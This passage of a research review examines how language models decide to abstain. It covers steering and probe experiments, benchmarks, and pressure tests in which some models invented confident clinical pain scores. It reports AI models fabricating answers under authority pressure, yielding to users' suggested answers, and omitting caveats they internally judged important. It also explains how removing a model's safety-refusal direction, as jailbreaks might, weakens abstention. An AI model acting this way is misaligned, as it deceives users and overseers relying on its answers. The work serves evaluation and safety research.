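The researchers built the steering vector from two groups of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In the first group, its confidence in the best option was far above its confidence in abstaining (0.64 against 0.12 on average). In the second, the two were nearly equal (0.29 against 0.27). The vector is the difference between the groups' average hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Every answer in both groups was right, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

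Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The table shows the results at the two extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the reported coverage and accuracy.

| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

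Between the two extremes, Gemma gave about 60 more answers per 100 questions, and about half of the additional answers were right. Accuracy on answered questions therefore fell, but only by 5.5 percentage points.

Steering could have reduced abstention by raising the model's confidence in its answers, or by changing its decision rule so that it was more willing to answer at the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that 67% of the effect came from the shift in confidence and 26% from the change in decision rule.

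The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "5" had the highest probability. The researchers measured shifted confidence as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the probability of "5", so a large value is nearly the same thing as abstaining less. The steering vector has a similar problem. The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by the probability of "5", so the vector may carry a general tendency to choose that option as well as confidence in the answer.

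### Following a stated threshold

In phase 4, a perfectly obedient model would switch from answering to abstaining when the stated threshold passed its own confidence. GPT-4o switched much earlier. If $C$ is its phase 1 confidence in percent, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is roughly

$$T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6 .$$

| Confidence | Switching point for an obedient model | Switching point for GPT-4o |
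|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o was thus too cautious at every level, but the instruction did change how often it abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues instead stated a penalty for errors, which had almost no effect on their models. The phase 4 prompt may have worked better because it told the model to estimate a confidence silently, compare it with the threshold, and then answer or abstain. A stated penalty leaves the model to work out the threshold itself.

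The prompt's wording also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The findings therefore describe only models and prompts that produce abstentions.

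When the researchers used token probabilities recorded in phase 4 itself, these almost fully determined whether GPT-4o abstained, and the stated threshold added little because the probabilities already reflected the instruction. A developer who reads confidence from token probabilities when the prompt contains a demand may therefore also be measuring the model's reaction to the demand.

### Two stages, and two places where pressure could act

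Kumaran and colleagues summarise their results in a two-stage model. In the first stage, the language model forms a confidence $C$ in its best answer. In the second, it compares $C$ with a threshold $T$ and abstains with probability

$$\Pr(\text{abstain})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{T-C}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turns a probe's output into a confidence, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the switch is. For GPT-4o in phase 2, $T$ was about 77 and $\tau$ about 20, in percentage points.

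The study did not test adversarial pressure. But if the two-stage model is right, pressure could suppress an abstention at either stage, by lowering the threshold or raising the confidence. The next table shows both cases for a question on which GPT-4o starts with a confidence of 57%. The 40-point shifts are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Confidence | Threshold | Chance of abstaining |
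|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 57% | 77% | 73% |
| Pressure lowers the threshold | 57% | 37% | 27% |
| Pressure raises the confidence | 97% | 77% | 27% |

The last two rows have the same chance of abstaining, but they differ greatly for a user. If only the threshold has moved, the confidence is still 57%, and a deployer who can read it can discard the answer. Only a change in the confidence itself would produce confident fabrications, which the same filter would let through. An order to always give a number might act mainly on the threshold, while false evidence for a particular answer might act mainly on the confidence.

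The separation may be less clean, since the token probabilities in phase 4 changed with the instruction. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single digit and no written reasoning. A model that reasons at length can become more or less sure along the way, so a single comparison at the end may describe it poorly.

### Stated confidence predicts commitment

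The study found at least two kinds of confidence, although the two-stage model treats confidence as one number. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and each helped predict abstention when the other was already known. This held in all four models analyzed, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

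Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up by examining what a model's stated confidence measures. The model first answered a question and then, in a separate call, stated its confidence in the answer, without having been told that it could later abstain. Later, given the question and its answer again, it chose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

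Each confidence signal then has two AUROCs. One measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model stands by from those it withdraws. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}} .$$

A positive gap means that the signal predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Four models without written reasoning, each tested on two sets of questions, gave these results:

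| Signal | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, verbal scale | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token-probability confidence | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0–100 scale excludes one case in which the model stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers. Token probabilities show no consistent gap, although the gap was clearly positive in a few cases.

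The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models, on questions ranging from multiple choice to very hard free-form problems. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities were less useful in these models because much of the uncertainty is spread over the written reasoning before the final answer. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison.

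A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every answer to which it gives less than 60%, its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly but correctness imperfectly, because some answers at 70% are wrong and some at 50% are right. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If it had contained only further evidence about correctness, it should have predicted both.

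This test assumes that token probabilities capture nearly all the information that stated confidence carries about correctness. Part of the overlap may also arise because both the stated confidence and the later decision come from calls in which the model reads its own earlier answer, whereas the token probabilities come from the moment of answering.

#### A commitment signal in the hidden state

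Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer, before any prompt about abstaining. A probe for whether the model would later withdraw its answer reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. The answers formed two clusters along the withdrawal probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew.

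Most of this signal appeared only after the model had answered. At the last token of the question, before the answer options, the decision probe reached 0.68.

Kumaran then steered the model with a vector for stated confidence, calculated as the difference between the average hidden states for high and low stated confidence. Kumaran first removed the part this vector shared with an equivalent vector for token probabilities. The hidden states came from the first stage, where the model had no option to abstain, so this vector avoids the main weakness of the earlier one. Steering towards low stated confidence raised abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence lowered it slightly, though there was little room for a fall because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The token-probability vector, with the shared part removed, also changed abstention.

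This experiment used one model and 200 test questions. Kumaran could not repeat it in Gemma 3, where the two vectors were too similar to separate. The experiment supports the idea that stated confidence and abstention draw on a common internal state, but it does not show that stating a confidence causes the later decision.

A stated confidence of 90% is therefore better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right. If pressure makes a model less likely to change an answer, its stated confidence could rise even if the answer is no more likely to be right. This is also an inference, because Kumaran did not test models under pressure.

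### A default "can't answer" circuit

These studies start with a model's existing confidence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the earlier step in which a model determines whether it can answer a question about a person. They traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a recognisable concept.

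When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a person. The tracing showed that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and that an unfamiliar name makes them more active. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

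To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty.

The same circuit can explain some fabrications. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model abstain. Itai and colleagues describe the general failure as a misfire in which the circuit switches off the default abstention when it should not.

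A language model's familiarity with a person is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about them. The association-driven errors in Cheang and colleagues' study also suggest this. In the two-stage model, familiarity may raise confidence before the language model recalls an answer.

Before any chat training, a base model already has internal directions that separate entities it knows from those it doesn't. Steering the chat version along these directions can make it abstain when asked about people it knows, or invent facts about people it doesn't. Chat training therefore appears to have connected an existing signal to abstention.

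However, the circuit is only a partial explanation. The Anthropic researchers had to push the features far beyond their natural activity to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model abstain when asked about Michael Jordan. They also studied only a few example prompts.

### Do abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a chat model's hidden states largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. If abstention depends on the same direction, a jailbreak (any method of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse) could also make the model invent answers.

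Two studies from autumn 2026 compared the directions for abstention and safety refusal. Son and colleagues used 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that called for abstention, one that called for a safety refusal, and an answerable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in hidden states between the refused prompts and their answerable versions. They did this in three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in a retrained version of each.

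The two directions were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between them. These values follow from the cosine similarity, so they are not further evidence of alignment, and even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

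A stronger result came from training a classifier on one kind of refusal and testing it on the other. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions was 80–86% accurate on abstentions. One trained on abstentions was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds differed markedly only in the last layers, where abstentions favoured words such as "presently" and safety refusals favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

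Itai and colleagues found much less alignment in Qwen3-4B. They compared the most effective directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety:

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and safety | 0.19 |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.16 |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.09 |

These values are low, but two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so some overlap is real. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference between the studies. Son and colleagues wrote both kinds of refused prompt from the same templates. Itai and colleagues took their knowledge questions and harmful instructions from unrelated datasets, so their two directions may also reflect differences in topic and format. Itai and colleagues also compared directions from different layers, whereas Son and colleagues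 report the layer with the highest agreement.

#### What happens when the safety direction is removed

The experiments most relevant to jailbreaks test how weakening safety refusal affects abstention. Son and colleagues only added directions, which usually made the models refuse more, but Itai and colleagues also subtracted them. Subtracting the safety direction from Qwen3-4B reduced its abstentions on questions about invented entities. In one example, the model first abstained on a question about a nonexistent film character, but after the subtraction it named an actress, also invented, who had supposedly played her.

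Changing the safety or missing-knowledge direction affected all three kinds of abstention, but changing the ambiguity direction did not affect safety refusals. A direction could therefore affect another kind of abstention even when its cosine similarity to that kind's direction was low.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety refusals collapsed after the safety direction was removed, but the model still declined 30–50% of requests in categories such as incomplete or unanswerable questions. Abstention must therefore depend partly on something other than that direction.

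The mechanism that produces an abstention may have several parts. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered a model that answers questions about images, using a few features that were active when it correctly abstained or correctly answered. Steering worked best when the question did not fit the image or the answer options did not fit the question, and less well when the only problem was that the correct option was missing. In text-only tests on a second small model, Qwen3.5-2B, steering helped most with unanswerable mathematics problems and less with questions that required combining several facts.

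How researchers compute a direction also affects what it contains. Kazei compared the probe direction for abstention in Qwen3-1.7B with the simple difference of averages that most studies of safety refusal use. The simple difference also picked up the question's topic and how recent its subject was. Matched prompts, like those of Son and Itai and their colleagues, reduce this problem but cannot remove it entirely, because invented and real names differ in other ways besides whether the model knows them.

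On this evidence, a jailbreak that suppresses the part of refusal shared with abstention should also weaken abstention, but not eliminate it. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as harmless might leave abstention intact, because the model would never start to refuse and the shared part would still work on other questions. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of jailbreak, and all used fairly small open-weight models.

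The overlap also creates a risk for ordinary developers. Itai and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to reduce a model's excessive abstention may also weaken its safety refusals. In Qwen3-4B, subtracting the missing-knowledge direction did reduce safety refusals.

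## Benchmark results for released models

Researchers can benchmark any released model, including large commercial ones whose hidden states they cannot read. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and chose 17. They built three more from mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question, so a word problem might ask for a total without giving any of the numbers. The 20 datasets cover the six types of unanswerable question described in the first section.

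The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores do not reflect newer models. Abstention varied widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out details about the patient. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining, and they tended to be worse at it on questions whose answers had changed since a model's training.

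### Reasoning training and abstention

In the best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were built from. The two were DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. In one example, s1 made up the facts missing from a problem and then solved it.

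An average over two pairs of models is weak evidence for a general rule, and both reasoning models had learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models. A further experiment on s1.1 supports the rule, since raising the model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy while its abstention stayed level or got worse. The same experiment on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

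The other experiment used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Abstention fell during that stage, as one would expect from a reward that gives no credit for abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models cannot reason properly about uncertainty, but some of their results suggest a less serious problem. Both kinds of model abstained more, with little loss of precision, when a system prompt described the situations that call for abstention. The models must therefore have already been able to tell many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but had not been acting on the difference. The reasoning models also often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer.

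### Recognising an unsolvable problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key condition. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

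The failures took two forms. In some, the model made up the missing information and answered. In others, often after noticing the flaw, it kept going back over the problem until it reached its 10,000-token limit.

To test whether the models had already recognised that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers interrupted them partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have run out of tokens, it abstained correctly. The models could usually also explain what was wrong with the problem, but this result is weaker because the prompt said that the problem was unanswerable, which makes the flaw easier to find.

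As further evidence, most linear probes could separate solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. But each probe averaged its predictions over the tokens of the reasoning so far, which often included statements of doubt, so the probes may partly have picked up doubts that a reader could also see.

The signal was still useful. Liu and colleagues monitored each model's hidden states as it reasoned and intervened to encourage abstention when those states indicated an unsolvable problem.

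| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | Same, with the intervention | Accuracy on solvable problems | Same, with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

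Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5. Some of this gain probably comes from stopping the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. A method designed only to shorten reasoning raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention from 21.1% to 56.3%, although the model's accuracy on solvable problems fell by 7 points.

### Whether models abstain on the right questions

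Abstaining is always correct on an unsolvable problem, but on an ordinary factual question it is correct only if the model would have answered wrongly. A benchmark that records only "I don't know" can't show whether it would have. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, therefore run the test twice. The model may abstain in the first pass, and in the second a new prompt requires it to answer the questions it declined.

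For the 100-question model from the first section, the two passes would give these counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 48 | 12 |
| Abstained at first, then had to answer | 8 | 32 |

The researchers estimate the Refusal Index from four such counts. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. A model that is always more likely to abstain on harder questions scores 1. The estimate assumes that the two probabilities are related in the same way as two jointly normal variables. The model given 100 questions scores about 0.79. If it had picked its 40 abstentions at random, about 18 of the 40 forced answers would have been wrong instead of 32, and the index would have been close to zero.

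Actual models did much worse than the invented one. Five open-weight models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, 0.32 on a test in which half the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when the passages contradicted themselves.

Pan, Xu and colleagues also gave models four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. Abstention rates changed a lot, but the index hardly changed for most models. Gemma 3 12B was the main exception. This fits the two-stage model of Kumaran and colleagues, in which a cautious prompt moves the threshold for answering but leaves the order of the language model's confidences mostly unchanged. A developer can therefore prompt a model to abstain more often, but the abstentions probably won't be better chosen.

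Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index across 16 models from 2024 and 2025. The model's developer mattered more. The two Claude models, 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4, scored highest, while the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. The index's rankings were not very consistent across test settings. Their agreement was 0.47, compared with 0.87 for accuracy rankings, on a measure where identical rankings score 1 and random ones score 0.25.

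### Right, wrong and abstained in recent models

A single rate doesn't describe how a model responds to questions it can't answer, so the table shows all three possible outcomes for some newer models. It doesn't rank the models because the tests differ in difficulty.

| Model and test | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, SimpleQA | 71% | about 1% | 28% | 43 |
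| Gemini 3 Pro, SimpleQA, abstaining when two answers disagree | 61% | about 30% | 9% | 52 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 12.9% | 27.0% | 33 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 57–78.5% | 0–43% | 0–21.5% | 57 |

The Gemini rows are derived from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published for Google's late-2025 model, which abstained on almost none of the questions it didn't get right. The third row comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, on the company's own set of hard factual questions. Mythos Preview abstained on about a third of the questions it didn't get right and answered the rest incorrectly.

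Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience in the last row. AA-Omniscience is an independent benchmark of factual questions in economically important fields, answered without web search. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it penalises guessing. But a model that gets 57% right and abstains on the rest scores the same as one that answers every question and gets 21.5% wrong. The table therefore gives the ranges consistent with the net score alone.

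Models have improved quickly by this measure. When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, the best score was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero. Mythos 5.1 scores 57, though Anthropic tested it on only the public part of the questions.

Knowing more raises a model's net score even if it is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first on the benchmark for both its overall index and its accuracy, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It ranked 15th for avoiding hallucination, which the benchmark measures by how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it fails to give the correct answer. Fable 5 knew more of the answers than its rivals, but when it didn't know one, it was more likely than many of them to guess.

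Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the extra right and wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out. The two models are about equally useful to a user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good. On this evidence, Mythos 5 is the better choice for anyone who minds errors more than that, such as a physician looking up a dose.

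In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

OpenAI has reported error rates for responses to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, down from 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. These rates are much lower than those in the table because most everyday prompts are far easier than questions chosen to make leading models fail. Without an abstention rate or the number of claims per response, we can't tell whether errors fell because the newer model could answer more questions correctly or because it made fewer claims. The models that Wang and colleagues trained to give truthful long answers improved partly by writing much shorter answers.

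Later progress was less steady. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 showed more overconfident answers, though OpenAI suspected that some of the flagged cases were false positives.

Factual benchmarks also leave out judgements that have no answer key. The newest Claude models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 for biology research. The account describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overrated the originality of small variations on existing work. Human graders made this judgement without anyone measuring expected calibration error, but a researcher relying on the model could still be misled.

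### Internal signals in released products

We found no public report of a developer using internal uncertainty signals in a released product, but Anthropic reports reading a model's internal states before release. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at one token in ordinary language. A Claude-based investigator then looks for places where the description differs from what the model wrote, and people review the patterns it finds.

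In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 internally represented a caveat as important but left it out of its response. An uncertainty signal would need to catch this kind of mismatch. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal use.

### How graders and prompts shape the scores

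Abstentions have no fixed wording, so a grader must decide which responses count. AbstentionBench uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a model that abstains on 20% of unanswerable questions would score 27% and one that abstains on 80% would score 73%, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to about 46. The grader could also favour one model's style over another's if it errs more on hedged responses than on blunt ones.

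AbstentionBench results also depend on how much of the response the grader sees. The grader normally judges only the final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also showed it the reasoning, it counted more abstentions, but more of them were on questions the model should have answered.

Safety refusals complicate the scores of recent commercial models. Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which included the older model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that also included the older model's answers and a second that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions triggered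 a refusal. A grader that recorded these refusals as abstentions would make the model look unsure about biology when its safeguards had stopped it from answering.

The prompt influences these results at least as much as the grader does. Liu and colleagues told their models exactly when to reply "I don't know", the first pass of the Refusal Index allows abstention, and AA-Omniscience scores an abstention higher than an error. None of these tests includes a user who objects when the model abstains. They measure how willing a model is to abstain when it is allowed to, and two models with the same score may behave differently once a user insists on an answer.

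## Pressure experiments on abstention

An answer given under pressure is not necessarily a fabrication, because the model may have been able to answer all along or may have used a clue in the question that the researcher overlooked. To count fabrications, a researcher needs questions that nobody could answer from the text alone. The clinical pain study by De and Pavuluri, which supplied the opening example of the first section, uses such questions and tests whether they are unanswerable.

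### Transcripts with no answer in them

The recordings come from 51 speakers in the TAME Pain corpus. The speakers read neutral sentences with one hand in cold or warm water and regularly stated their current pain as a number. This produced 5,750 recordings with no words about pain and 1,294 that contain the rating. The neutral sentences came in random order, so the choice of sentence did not depend on the speaker's pain.

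De and Pavuluri checked this by training two classifiers to predict whether someone reading a neutral sentence was in pain. Both used logistic regression and were tested only on speakers absent from their training data. The first used 15 features of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, and reached an AUROC of 0.622 (95% interval 0.553 to 0.662). The second used the words and reached 0.489 (0.418 to 0.504), no better than chance. The sound classifier may partly have detected cold water rather than pain, but this doesn't matter for the test because a model that receives only the transcript gets neither signal.

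Seven models then rated the speaker's pain from transcripts. Each reply had to contain a score from 1 to 10 (or a blank), an abstention flag, and a confidence between 0 and 1. When the prompt was polite and said that abstaining was acceptable, six models abstained on 99–100% of the neutral transcripts, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91%. Without that permission, Llama's rate fell to 58%, while the other six stayed at 97% or above.

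When the transcript contained a spoken rating, the models extracted it correctly 94–100% of the time, so they were not simply declining everything. Their stated confidence in these ratings was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of at most 0.10. A hospital that tested the models only on such transcripts would have seen little difference between six of them.

### Authority, a false premise and a suggestion

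For the pressure tests, De and Pavuluri used 51 neutral transcripts, one from each speaker, and three framings:

- **Authority:** a physician needs a rating immediately, and abstaining is not an option.
- **False premise:** the intake notes describe significant pain, and the model should confirm its level.
- **Suggestion:** the user puts the pain at about 8 and asks for the model's own number.

Each framing had three phrasings, which gave 153 trials per model and framing. The reply format allowed a blank even when the prompt ruled one out.

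A forced answer counted as a confident fabrication if its stated confidence was at least 0.7. The transcripts could not justify that much confidence in any score. Even the best guess, the corpus's most common rating of 1, would be right for only 46.9% of the recordings.

| Model | Abstained under authority, average (range across phrasings) | Average confidence of answers under authority | Confident fabrications, authority | Confident fabrications, suggestion |
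|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% (92–100%) | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% (90–100%) | 0.17 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% (29–100%) | 0.16 | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% (14–92%) | 0.63 | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% (18–100%) | 0.27 | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% (29–45%) | 0.77 | 53% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% (0–45%) | 0.76 | 76% | 99% |

The fabrication rates are shares of all trials, including those in which the model abstained. Under the false premise, no model fabricated in more than 16% of trials.

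De and Pavuluri conclude that confident fabrication is specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The authority results support this, but the suggestion results support it less. Gemini fabricated confidently on only 10% of suggestion trials, while GPT-4o mini did so on 42%. GPT-4o mini's average confidence under authority was also just below the cut-off, so a slightly lower cut-off might have classed many more of its answers as confident fabrications. Only Llama fabricated confidently at a high rate under both framings.

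Some of the invented scores seem to come from irrelevant details in the text. One transcript contained "10 inches", and a model under authority pressure rated the pain 10 with a confidence of 1.0. De and Pavuluri also varied the patient's described ethnicity to see whether it affected the invented scores. They found no significant difference between the Black and White versions, but the samples were too small to rule one out.

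### Why a low-confidence forced answer is a different failure

GPT-5.2 gave a score in 43% of the authority trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 63%. GPT-5.2's answers had an average confidence of 0.27. When De and Pavuluri varied the patient's ethnicity, its forced score was always 1, which is the most common rating in the corpus and therefore the best available guess. If the 51 transcripts resemble the rest of the corpus, the chance that a score of 1 is right is higher than 0.27.

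A program that discards every score with a confidence below 0.7 would remove nearly all of GPT-5.2's forced answers but let through about 84% of Gemini's (53 of every 63). GPT-5.2's low-confidence scores are still failures, since the correct response was a blank, and a score could end up in a patient's record without its confidence. But the hospital can prevent that harm by keeping the confidence with each score and acting on it.

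In Kumaran and colleagues' two-stage model, GPT-5.2's low confidence is consistent with a lowered threshold for answering. Gemini's high confidence is harder to interpret because it abstained on all the neutral transcripts when asked politely, so there is no earlier confidence in a score to compare with. Pressure may have raised its confidence, or Gemini may report high confidence in any score it gives.

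The study is also limited to a single dataset of young volunteers, with an average age of 21, and to only 51 transcripts for the pressure tests. Confidence was self-reported, so the results don't show whether token probabilities would have separated the fabrications from supported answers. The models also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.

### How much depends on the wording

GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of the transcripts under one phrasing of the authority framing and on 100% of the same transcripts under another. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because with 51 cases the 95% interval around 18% runs from about 10% to 30%. The average across all three phrasings was 57%, so the rate for the third was about 53%. A tester who used only one phrasing could have reported that GPT-5.2 never gives way to pressure, gives way half the time, or usually gives way, depending on the phrasing.

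Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar range, but its average implies that the middle of its three rates was about 87%, so most of its failures came from one phrasing. The study doesn't isolate which words made the difference. Three phrasings are too few to establish a worst case, since a fourth could produce an even lower rate.

Other research finds that wording matters much less. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models against a user who kept pushing a particular answer. The models adopted that answer in 15.0% of cases when the user only repeated it, 12.9% when the user added fallacious arguments and 13.2% when the user made emotional appeals. Of the adoptions that lasted to the final turn, 84% began right after the first push.

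The two results are compatible. An average over eight models can hide large effects in individual ones. This study also measured whether models adopted a particular answer, whereas De and Pavuluri's authority prompts demanded any answer at all. A prompt that forbids abstention may affect a model differently from one that argues for a particular answer.

The required format of a reply can create pressure even when the user applies none. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports that abstention seen in free text is fragile once a form requires a value. Some software blocks any token that would break the format, so a model filling in a required field that accepts only a number from 1 to 10 has no way to abstain. De and Pavuluri's format always accepted a blank, so their results may understate what happens in products with stricter forms.

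### Wrong hints

Pressure can also come from a wrong answer that is already in the conversation. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, first asked four open-weight models hard research questions without giving them any sources. When a model answered wrongly, they saved its answer as a hint and asked the question again with supplied passages, with or without the hint. The models could not search in this part of the study.

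In the condition most relevant to abstention, the passages were on topic but did not contain the answer. Without a hint, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 383 questions. The researchers then edited the conversation so that Gemma appeared to have confidently stated a wrong answer. Gemma still abstained on 190 of the 383 questions, but it gave that wrong answer on 160 and a different wrong answer on 31. The other two responses failed.

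Some of these abstentions would probably have changed without a hint. Each condition used one response, sampled with some randomness, and the 383 questions were chosen because Gemma had abstained on them the first time. Abstention fell by 31.9 percentage points across all of Gemma's questions, a measure that avoids this selection effect. However, the hint was Gemma's own earlier guess, so the experiment doesn't show how readily it would accept a falsehood that someone else had made up.

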